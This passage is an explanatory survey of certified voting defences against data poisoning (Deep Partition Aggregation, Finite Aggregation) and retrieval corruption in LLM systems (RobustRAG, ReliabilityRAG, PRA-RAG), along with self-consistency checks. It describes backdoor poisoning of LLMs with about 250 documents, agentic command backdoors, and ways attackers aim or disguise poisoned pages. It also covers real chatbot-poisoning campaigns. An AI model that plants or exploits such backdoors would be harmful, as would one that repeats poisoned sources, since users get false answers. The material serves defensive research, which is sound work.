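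Voting can help even when all the models train on the same data, if the errors in the data are random. In *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*, Chan, Narayanan and colleagues gave 30% of a set of German traffic signs random wrong labels and trained seven networks of different designs on it. One network mistook a 70 km/h speed limit sign for a right-hand bend sign, but four of the seven classified it correctly and won the vote. With 50% wrong labels, four networks misclassified the sign, each in a different way, so a voter could at least detect the disagreement. Chan and colleagues did not test deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker would choose labels that lead all seven networks to the same mistake.

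### One inserted example, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned separation into a method with a certified guarantee, a proof that a limited amount of poison cannot change an answer. It has three steps:

1. A hash function, a fixed calculation that turns an example into a number, assigns each training example to one of k parts. For pictures, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, divided the sum by k and used the remainder.
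2. The developer trains one model on each part.
3. All k models vote on each new input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the developer assigned examples to the parts in rotation, inserting one example could move every later example to a different part and affect every model. Training must also be exactly repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each part and fixed the random numbers used in training.

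An inserted example lands in one part, so it can change only one model and one vote. At worst, it takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result is therefore safe from

(n₁ − n₂) / 2

insertions, rounded down. (If the lead is an even number and the rule for breaking ties favours the runner-up, the figure is one lower.)

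Suppose 35 of 50 models vote for the winner and 10 for the runner-up. The lead is 25, so the vote tolerates 12 inserted examples. Even if each one moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up, the winner still leads by 23 to 22, but a thirteenth could reverse the result. Deleting an example counts the same as inserting one. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the altered version may belong in a different part, so the vote tolerates only six alterations.

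The guarantee doesn't require the models to fail independently. Like Schneider's rule that 2f + 1 channels can outvote f bad ones, it assumes a limit on the number of bad channels but holds however they behave. The developer doesn't need a clean copy of the data either. If the data already contain up to 12 inserted examples, removing them would not change the models' answer, though that answer may still be wrong for other reasons.

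The guarantee also covers backdoors, the hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that this holds only if the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data.

### What small parts cost

No vote among k models can tolerate more than k/2 insertions, so a strong guarantee takes many parts. But more parts mean fewer examples for each model. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on the MNIST digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs and a set of German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions that the vote provably withstands while still giving the right answer on at least half of the test pictures:

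| Data | Parts | Pictures per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

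By then, networks trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures were well above 90% accurate, so a guarantee against nine insertions meant giving up more than 20 percentage points of accuracy. With 250 parts, accuracy was lower and the guarantee was also weaker, because poorly trained models agree less often, which shrinks the winning label's lead.

MNIST digits are so simple that a model can learn something from 20 of them. A single model was wrong about half the time, but the vote was right 93% of the time because the wrong votes were spread over the nine other digits.

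Models that learn well from few examples lose less accuracy when each is trained on a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi also considered an attacker who can change the labels but not the pictures. All the models can then learn general features from the whole set of pictures, and each uses only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, the vote on CIFAR-10 was 89% accurate and tolerated 392 false labels for at least half of the test pictures.

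Training many networks on separate parts of the data need not take longer than training one large network. Wang and Feizi used 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories, and made each network narrower because it had less to learn. Training 16 small networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large network. But the small networks took 78 seconds to classify 50,000 pictures, while the large one took 14. Wang and Feizi estimate how many parts a dataset can support by dividing its size by the number of examples the task requires.

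### Using each example several times

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) improved the guarantee by letting the parts overlap. The method, Finite Aggregation, divides the data into k × d small pieces and trains k × d models, each on d pieces. With k = 50 and d = 4, each of the 200 models still learns from a fiftieth of the data, but each example is now used to train four models.

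An inserted example can now change four votes out of 200, the same share as one out of 50. The guarantee improves because the developer knows which four models share a piece and how they vote. If three of them vote for the winner and one already votes for the runner-up, a poisoned example in that piece can move only three votes, so it narrows the lead by six rather than eight. With the original method, the developer has to assume that every insertion does the maximum damage.

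Finite Aggregation raised the share of test images with a guarantee by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs, with the same accuracy as before. These gains are modest, given that the method requires d times as many models.

Wang and Feizi list several later variants. Run-Off Election adds a second round of voting, which gives somewhat stronger provable guarantees with the same models. Temporal Aggregation divides the data by when it was collected, which protects against attacks that start too late or don't last long enough. Wang and Feizi also mention the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which implies that these voting methods are already close to the best possible if the models learn from as few examples as possible. If it is true, further progress will have to come mainly from better learning rather than better voting methods.

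### About 250 documents

Companies first train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Researchers used to measure the threat of poisoning at this stage, called pretraining, by the percentage of the text that was poisoned. By that measure, large models are safer because they train on more text, so an attacker would have to publish far more to reach the same percentage.

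Souly, Rando and colleagues published evidence against this in October 2025, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, which is roughly the most efficient use of computing power, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data, and trained three models for each combination of size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents, 72 in total.

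The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this backdoor because they could measure it without further training. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough in models of every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

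In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues planted another during fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task, and it made the model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

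The figure of 250 applies to simple backdoors in fairly small models. In Souly and colleagues' own tests, the pretraining backdoors did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. More harmful behaviour can survive it, but seems to need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command. In the one model tested with 2,500 poisoned documents, the trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts after all the later training, even with 32 tries at each prompt. A different kind of trigger worked on 93% of prompts when poison made up 0.1% of the text.

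### What it would take to outvote 250 documents

The winning answer must lead by about 500 votes to be guaranteed against 250 inserted documents. A developer therefore needs more than 500 separately trained models, even if they all agree. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens. A 500th of that is 520 million tokens, which at 20 tokens per parameter is the right amount for a model with 26 million parameters. The developer would replace one model with 500, each 500 times smaller, and an attacker could still exceed the guarantee by publishing a few hundred more documents.

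The guarantee requires so many parts because it assumes that a single poisoned document can take over a model. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that it takes between 100 and 250 documents. If so, splitting the data into a few parts might be enough to leave too few poisoned documents in each for the attack to work. With three parts, 250 poisoned documents come to about 83 in each, fewer than the 100 that failed.

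The next table shows how many documents an attacker would need if 250 in one part are enough to plant a backdoor in the model trained on that part. An attacker who knows the hash can adjust each document until it lands in a chosen part, and so needs to poison only a majority of the parts. An attacker who doesn't know the hash has to spread documents across all the parts.

| Parts | Share of 250 documents in each part | Needed if the attacker can aim | Needed if the attacker cannot aim | Insertions tolerated by guarantee if all models agree |
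|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83 | 500 | about 750 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | 750 | about 1,250 | 2 |
| 9 | 28 | 1,250 | about 2,250 | 4 |

Dilution would therefore force an attacker to use several times as much poison, but it wouldn't rule out an attack. Keeping the hash secret would help. This is an inference from experiments in which every model learned from all of the poison. Testing it would require dividing one poisoned collection of text, training a model on each part and checking whether the trigger still determines the vote.

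Dividing the data reduces the number of poisoned examples per model but leaves their share the same. Fine-tuning experiments support the idea that this would help. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained 161 models with different mixtures of clean and poisoned examples. No backdoor took hold reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. Near the threshold, the result depended on random choices made in training, so a developer could not rely on staying just below it to prevent a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' 1.4% figure also suggests that poisoned examples may have some effect even when there are too few to create a reliable backdoor.

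### Splitting the data for fine-tuning

Training a separate model on each part of the data takes much less computation when fine-tuning than when training from scratch, because every model can start from the same pretrained one. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapted the method to language models that write text. The models vote on one token, and all of them add the winning token to the text before voting on the next.

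Ghitu and Wicker also calculate how much poison it would take to produce a particular harmful answer, which can be more than it takes to change the answer at all. In the earlier example with 35 votes for the winner and 10 for the runner-up, 13 insertions could make the runner-up win. An answer that starts with no votes would need 18.

Their largest test involved an AI agent that chooses which software tool to use. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on each part, which took under two hours in total on one graphics processor. For the median test question, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the agent choose another valid tool. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On one processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3,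 although a developer with enough processors could run all 500 models at once.

By coincidence, 249 is almost exactly the number of documents in Souly and colleagues' attack, but this guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so if that model already contained a backdoor, they could all inherit it and vote for the attacker's answer.

The guarantees for free-form replies were much weaker. With 20 models fine-tuned on human preferences between replies, the part of a reply provably unaffected by a single changed training example averaged only about six tokens, or eight with Run-Off Election.

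In practice, voting worked better than these guarantees suggest. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. That much poison reaches every part of the data, so the guarantee no longer applies. Voting among the 20 models still lowered the attack success rate in all 24 comparisons with a single model, in the worst case from 48.9% to 5.7%.

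Dilution may explain this, since each model saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples. Voting can also suppress a behaviour that each model shows only sometimes. If every model brings up Tesla in a third of its replies, at different moments, the word will rarely get the most votes. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations. The attack was also not designed to defeat a vote.

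### One model for each supplier

Assigning examples to parts at random works badly if a whole vendor is corrupt. A company that buys training data from four vendors may get thousands of bad examples from one of them, and assigning examples by hash would spread these over all the parts. If the company instead trains one model on each vendor's data, the bad vendor controls only one of the four models, however many bad examples it delivers.

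Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, use this arrangement to fine-tune language models. They first train a separate "teacher" model on each source. To generate a reply, they take the lowest probability that any teacher gives each possible next token, then rescale these probabilities to add up to one. A token therefore gets little weight if only one teacher gives it a high probability. They then train a "student" model on these replies, so that only one model has to run when people use the system.

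In one test, teachers learned from two sources to end replies with a joke, but they also learned a different unwanted opening word from each source. The student ended 94% of 320 replies with a joke and never used either opening word. In a more realistic test, all four teachers learned to recognise what a user wants, and up to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. For this test, Narang and colleagues used a related rule that changes the original model's probabilities only where all the teachers move them in the same direction. The students recognised the user's intent about 87% of the time, up from 66% before fine-tuning, and gave bad advice in at most 5% of replies to medical questions.

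If the vote must be unanimous, one good source can block a harmful behaviour, but one incomplete source can also block a useful one. When one of four sources left out the joke, the unanimous rule produced no jokes, while a rule requiring three of four kept them in 104 of 128 replies. In the medical test, the three-of-four rule let more harm through, with bad advice in 36 of 80 replies when three of the four teachers were bad.

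Unlike Deep Partition Aggregation, this method comes with no proof, and Narang and colleagues did not test it against suppliers who know the rule and adapt their data to it. The four teachers in the medical test shared much of their training data, so the test doesn't show that real vendors' data would differ enough. The company also has to know who its suppliers really are, because one person selling under several names can create the agreement the method relies on. The same problem arises with web pages that a model reads while answering a question.

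## Answering from several retrieved documents

A language model cannot have learned about events after its training, so many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a user asks a question, a search program finds the passages that seem most relevant, often five or ten, and the model writes an answer from them. Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT's web search both work this way. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a small model, Mistral-7B, answered 8% of questions about recent news correctly from memory and 69% when given ten passages from a Google search.

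A standard RAG system pastes all the retrieved passages into one prompt and produces one answer, so unlike a system with redundant channels, it has no second answer to compare with the first. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested the effect of false passages by altering facts in the text that a small Llama model had retrieved. The model was fooled in 0.4% of cases when every passage was genuine, 35.7% with one altered passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

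Adding more models at the end doesn't help if they all read the same prompt. In a test from *TriShieldRAG* (2026), models from three vendors read only poisoned passages. They had an agreement score of 0.96 and were wrong 99% of the time. To get separate channels, the system has to keep the passages apart before a model reads them.

### One answer from each passage

Xiang and colleagues built RobustRAG, the first system of this kind with a certified guarantee. It divides the passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. In the standard setting, each group is a single passage. A false passage can therefore corrupt only one answer, just as a poisoned example in Deep Partition Aggregation can change only one vote.

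Free-text answers are harder to count than votes, because "Everest" and "The highest is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two methods for handling this. The first extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passage.

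Suppose the question is which mountain is the highest, and one of the ten passages is false:

| Passages | Answer from each one alone |
|---|---|
| Six genuine | Everest |
| One genuine but mistaken | K2 |
| Two genuine but off the subject | I don't know |
| One false | Fuji |

For short answers from ten passages, RobustRAG keeps any keyword that appears in at least a fifth of the answers, not counting any "I don't know". Here, two answers are "I don't know", which leaves eight. A fifth of eight is 1.6, so a keyword must appear in at least two answers. RobustRAG therefore keeps "Everest", which appears in six, and drops "K2" and "Fuji", which appear in one each.

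An attacker who knew the other answers could write "K2" instead of "Fuji". Two answers would then contain "K2", so it would be kept along with "Everest", and the model might choose the wrong one. "Fuji" would still be removed, because no genuine passage supports it. The protection weakens when few passages deal with the question. If only five of the ten gave an answer, the one-fifth threshold would be a single answer, and one false passage could get any word accepted.

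RobustRAG's second method works as the model writes each token. For each passage separately, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The system adds up each token's probabilities across the passages and picks the token with the highest total. One passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the nine genuine passages give "Everest" a total of 6 and the runner-up a total of 1, the false passage can raise the runner-up only to 2. In long answers, if the top token's lead is too small, the system instead uses the token the model would have chosen without any passages.

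### What the certificate covers

To certify a test question, Xiang and colleagues work out every result that an attacker could cause. In the mountain example, the keyword list can only be "Everest" alone or "Everest" and "K2", so they run the model on both lists. If both answers are right, no single false passage can make the system answer that question wrongly, even if the attacker knows how the defence works. If more than 15 keywords are borderline, Xiang and colleagues count the question as uncertified because there are too many lists to try.

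This procedure requires the genuine passages and the correct answer, so it can measure how robust the system is on test questions. A user can't use it to check whether a particular answer is safe.

The next table gives the share of correct answers to 100 questions about recent news, with ten passages for each question:

| Model | How it uses the passages | No attack | One passage with hidden instructions | One passage with false facts | Certified against any one passage |
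|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All together | 69% | 5% | 16% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | Separately, by keywords | 71% | 72% | 72% | 38% |
| Mistral-7B | Separately, by probabilities | 62% | 57% | 56% | 37% |
| Llama-2-7B | All together | 61% | 1% | 9% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Separately, by keywords | 64% | 64% | 64% | 34% |
| Llama-2-7B | Separately, by probabilities | 61% | 59% | 60% | 31% |

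With so few questions, differences of a few points mean little, but separating the passages has a far larger effect. Both attacks already existed when Xiang and colleagues built RobustRAG, so an attack designed to beat it might do better. For Mistral with keywords, the best possible attack using one false passage would leave accuracy between the certified 38% and the measured 72%. The certified figure falls as the number of false passages grows, and reaches zero when five of the ten are false.

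### Questions that need several passages

Suppose a user asks where the director of a certain film was born. One passage names the director and another gives that person's birthplace. A model that reads only one of these passages has to say that it doesn't know. Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG only on questions that don't require combining passages. They suggest splitting harder questions into simple ones and running the method on each.

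Long answers also get worse, because they draw on details from many passages. On short biographies, Mistral scored 78.4 out of 100 with all the passages together and 64.8 with the keyword method. The probability method scored 71.2 with settings that favoured quality and 63.4 with settings that favoured robustness. Enlarging the groups to three passages each recovered the 7 points that the probability method had lost on news questions, but ten passages then make only four groups, and the certified accuracy fell.

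*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reduces this drawback by using the separate answers only to choose documents. It checks every pair of answers for contradictions and finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one the search engine ranked higher, since the top of the results is usually harder for an attacker to reach. The model then reads the chosen documents together.

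With GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, this brought biographies almost back to normal. The next table compares scores when an attacker hid instructions in one of ten documents:

| Method | No attack | Attack in the first document | Attack in the last document |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents together | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, by keywords | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

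In these tests, ReliabilityRAG also removed any document that was not enough by itself for the model to answer the question. It would therefore probably still fail on the question about the film director's birthplace, because it would discard both passages it needs.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares combinations of passages instead of single ones. The system converts each combination into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the combinations. It then builds the model's input from the combination at that cluster's centre. In one test with a fifth of the passages poisoned, the system was 71% accurate and attacks succeeded 1% of the time.

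The guarantee requires more than half of the combinations to contain no false passages, and larger combinations are more likely to contain one. Ten passages make 45 pairs. If two passages are false, 28 pairs are still clean, but if three are false, only 21 are, which is less than half. The method therefore tolerates four false passages out of ten if it uses single passages, two if it uses pairs and one if it uses groups of three.

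### How a few pages become a majority

All three systems rely on most of the retrieved passages being uncorrupted. Shen and colleagues' main proof holds only if at most a fifth are corrupt, and Tan and colleagues argue that poisoning many more would be impractical for an attacker. But the model reads only the few passages that the search program picks, so an attacker who writes pages to match the question could corrupt more than a fifth of them without writing a fifth of the web.

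Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, tested this with three passages per question that made the same false claim in different words. The model read the top five search results, which included at least one false passage in 94.1% of cases and all three, a majority, in 52.9%. When at least one was included, the attack succeeded 57.6% of the time without a defence and 51.2% with RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG. When there was no attack, these defences lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 21.6%. The setup favoured the attacker somewhat, because the false passages skipped the first stage of the search. The result is consistent with the guarantees, which don't cover cases where most of the passages are false.

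A system could try to recognise pages by the same author and count them once. Exact copies are easy to find. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, created groups of six passages that all support one false answer. A filter for overlapping words caught every group of near-identical copies, but none of the groups in which the wording varied. A filter that compares embeddings caught more of the varied groups, at a price:

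| Similarity needed to raise an alarm | Varied groups caught | Honest pairs on one topic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |

Varied wording also made a model more likely to give the false answer. Lee and Kim gave the model the six false passages, two passages that supported the right answer, and two others. The model gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time when the false passages were copies and 22.8% of the time when they were worded differently.

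Better filters can't fully solve this problem, because honest witnesses may also give identical reports. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves it with a small example. Two reports answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and both say yes. If the second is a copy of the first, the chance that the answer is yes is 70%. If the two are independent, it is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.5%.

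The reports are the same in both cases, so a system given only their text must give the same figure for both. In one of the cases, that figure will be off by at least 7 percentage points.

Bara then had a small language model estimate a fictional company's revenue from memos, and combined 16 of its reports as if they were independent. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true revenue 93% of the time when each report came from a different memo, but only 40% of the time when all 16 came from the same memo. Grouping the reports by similarity didn't distinguish these two cases. Varying how the memos presented their figures changed the number of groups by about 1.4 on average, but using four times as many memos changed it by only 0.04.

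Retrieved documents can agree on a false claim even when nobody cheats, because honest authors copy mistakes. The researcher Osmanovic Thunström invented a disease, bixonimania, and described it in fake preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing it as a real condition. According to the newsletter aicentral, a paper in the medical journal *Cureus* then cited the preprints, and the journal retracted it only after *Nature* asked about it. Before the retraction, a system that counted sources could have found a peer-reviewed paper that seemed to confirm the preprints.

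### Planted pages in practice

In March 2026, China's state broadcaster CCTV investigated companies that sell "generative engine optimization", which means publishing material so that chatbots will find and repeat it. Someone from the industry bought software on a shopping site and made up a smart wristband called the Apollo-9. The software wrote more than ten promotional articles, with fake customer reviews, and posted two of them to accounts the insider had prepared. Two hours later, when asked about the wristband, a chatbot described it, including its "quantum entanglement" sensors, and recommended it for older people. According to the text of the investigation on the news site Huanqiu, the answer came from a single made-up article. Three days later, several AI platforms were recommending the wristband without being asked about it by name, according to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning*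 (2026).

One seller told CCTV, as quoted by Huanqiu, that the work consists of supplying a complete "evidence chain" so that the model puts the client first when it cross-checks information from several sides. The service targets the kind of comparison that is supposed to catch false information.

In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes BBC reporter Thomas Germain's account of spending 20 minutes on a single web article that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the ranking, though Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. The chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching, because a day is too short to retrain a model.

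Voting would have helped little in either case, because the wristband and the contest were made up and no genuine page discusses them. The model would have answered "I don't know" from every unrelated page, and RobustRAG would have kept the keywords from the one remaining answer.

An attacker needs more pages on subjects that honest publishers do cover. A Moscow-based network called Pravda published about 3.6 million articles on 150 domains, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. When the company NewsGuard tested leading chatbots on the network's false stories, the chatbots repeated them 33.5% of the time, identified them as disinformation 48.2% of the time and gave no clear verdict the rest of the time.

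### Making the sources more independent

If text alone can't show whether two pages are independent, the system needs other information. The most direct kind is provenance, a record of where each page's content came from. In Lee and Kim's test, a system with provenance records could have counted the six false passages, which had one author, as a single source, giving the correct answer a two-to-one majority.

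Provenance records can show that two pages share a source, but as Bara points out, they cannot prove that the pages don't, because a shared source may have gone unrecorded. People who profit from looking independent also have a reason to falsify the records. A system that trusted only documented pages would exclude honest pages whose authors keep no records or need to stay anonymous. Counting all pages with a common source as one can also discard information, since two reporters may take different facts from the same document.

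A limit on pages per publisher, such as one page per domain, is easier to enforce. It forces an attacker to pay for more domains and make each of them rank well. But the Pravda network has enough domains to fill all ten places fifteen times over. The limit also removes useful pages when one health agency covers a drug's dose on one page and its side effects on another. On a blogging platform, it would treat thousands of unrelated authors as one publisher.

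The system can also check primary records, such as a company register, a court judgment or the data behind a study. Looking up the Apollo-9's manufacturer in an official register would have been a better check than reading ten more reviews. For many questions no such record exists, and those that do exist may be slow to obtain or hard to interpret. If the system relies on a single record, no other source can outvote an error in it. Records can also be forged. The bixonimania preprints looked like primary research, so the system must verify who issued a record before relying on it.

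Any rule that favours agreement may discard a correct source that disagrees with the majority. If nine pages repeat an old figure and one reports a correction, RobustRAG drops the correction because its keyword appears only once, and ReliabilityRAG drops it because it contradicts the other nine. Preferring the newest page would keep the correction, but Tan and colleagues describe an attack that presents the right answer as outdated and a false one as the update.

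Treating agreement between passages as suspicious can make a system less accurate when there is no attack. Li and colleagues built a filter that removes the group of passages most similar to each other and to the question. It cut the attack success rate from 57.6% to 16.7%, but accuracy without an attack fell from 32.8% to 19.2%, because genuine passages on the same subject also resemble each other. A milder version, which removed only groups of unusually similar passages, kept accuracy without an attack at 31.5% but let 33.1% of attacks succeed.

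A system can tell the user that the sources disagree and show both answers instead of choosing one. This detects the conflict without masking it, and a lone correct source stays visible. But the user has to judge between the answers, and an attacker who only wants to cast doubt on a true answer needs just one page.

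## Asking one model the same question many times

The easiest way to get a second answer is to ask the same model again. A language model chooses each token partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. A developer can sample several answers and take the most common one, which masks errors, or treat disagreement as a warning, which only detects them. Both methods rely on self-consistency, the agreement among the sampled answers. Neither needs a second model or more documents, but the samples differ only in the random choices.

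### Taking the most common answer

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning before each answer. They sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. This raised the score of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Current models solve nearly all such problems on the first attempt, which leaves little room for a similar gain, but this result is still the strongest evidence for the method.

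The lower score came from a single solution, for which the model always picked the most likely next token. Such a solution may not end in the model's most likely answer, because many solutions can lead to the same answer. Suppose the most likely solution has a probability of 20% and ends in 26, while three others have 15% each and all end in 18. Then 18 has a total probability of 45% and will usually win a vote.

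Wang and colleagues expected voting to favor right answers, because several valid lines of reasoning often lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. The right answer can then win without a majority. If a model is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over twelve wrong answers, the right answer gets about 16 of 40 votes and each wrong one about 2.

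Counting every vote equally worked as well as weighting votes by the model's own probabilities, because the model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities. When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability of its solution, adjusted for length, PaLM scored 74.1%. Voting also can't help if the model never produces the right answer. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of four words, the smallest model scored 0% with or without voting.

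### Disagreement as a sign of invention

A model trained on a lot of text about a famous footballer will describe his career in much the same way each time. When asked about someone obscure, it may invent a different career in every answer. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) used this difference to find invented facts without looking anything up.

SelfCheckGPT used GPT-3 to write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators checked the 1,908 sentences by hand and found errors in about 73% of them. GPT-3 then wrote 20 more passages on the same subject as each original, and ChatGPT judged whether each new passage supported each sentence of the original. Sentences with little support were considered likely to be wrong.

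The score for this test is roughly the average share of flagged sentences that are wrong, as the threshold for flagging loosens. Flagging at random scores 73 out of 100, and the best version of SelfCheckGPT scored 93. On a harder test, finding sentences that were completely made up, the method scored 53 and chance scored 30. This test left out passages that were invented from start to finish. Using the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the model's 20 samples raised the method's score from 53 to 65.

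Different wording can look like disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore grouped answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If a share p of the answers falls into each group, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over the groups. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. A high value is a warning that the model may be making up its answer.

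The measure was how often a wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a right one when one of each is picked at random. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. In one example, the method raised an alarm because some answers gave a full date and others gave only the year.

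Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't help when a model's answers are systematically wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception.

### What the vote converges on

Let P(a | x) be the probability that a model gives answer a to input x, where x is the whole prompt, including any forged document in it. Each sample is a separate draw from this distribution. As the number of samples grows, the share giving answer a approaches P(a | x), so the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give.

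Suppose a corrupted document makes 80% of samples give the attacker's answer, and the rest give the correct one. A vote of five then gives the attacker's answer 94% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other shares:

| Samples giving the attacker's answer | Vote of five gives it | Vote of fifteen gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |
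| 80% | 94% | 99.6% |

Voting therefore protects against an attack that usually fails, and makes one that usually works more reliable.

Using disagreement as an alarm works better in this example. If the system accepts an answer only when all the samples agree, the 80% attack gets through 33% of the time with five samples and about 4% with fifteen. But an attacker who can raise the share of wrong answers to 99% gets through 95% of the time with five samples and 86% with fifteen. This rule would also reject many uncorrupted questions on which the model's answers vary.

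Fortuna and Bertalanič tested the convergence on ordinary questions, using 13 open models with up to 20 billion parameters. Going from 2 samples to 30 raised average accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the test. They could predict the result of a vote to within half a point, on average, from how often the model gave each answer. On GSM8K, a single answer was right for 34% of the problems, and voting hardly improved on that. At least one of 30 answers was right for 54% of the problems, but the right answer often wasn't the most common one.

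These gains are far smaller than PaLM's, probably because most of the models had to give the answer before explaining it, so they could not vary their reasoning before answering. Two models that reasoned first anyway gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from voting. When Fortuna and Bertalanič instead made one model's sampling more random, the right answer turned up more often, but the vote was no more accurate because the other samples spread over wrong answers.

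Averaging numerical estimates has the same limit. When the models estimated unfamiliar quantities to the nearest power of ten, about 87% of the squared error came from a bias that all of a model's samples shared on a given question. Even an unlimited number of samples could have removed only the remaining 13%.

### Errors that repeat every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample. They compared the model's standard answer with 15 random samples and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. On science and trivia questions, larger models made fewer of the errors that varied between samples, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters.

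Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors (0.5 is chance). This gap is partly built into the comparison, since semantic entropy relies on disagreement between samples, and self-consistent errors show none. Most scores on self-consistent errors were below 0.5 because correct answers varied more than these wrong ones did.

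The model's internal values held some information that its answers did not. A small network trained on these values scored between 0.69 and 0.86 on self-consistent errors, and adding a second model's internal values improved every score. Two models may make different errors. A larger Llama model consistently repeated only 9.6% of one Qwen model's self-consistent errors.

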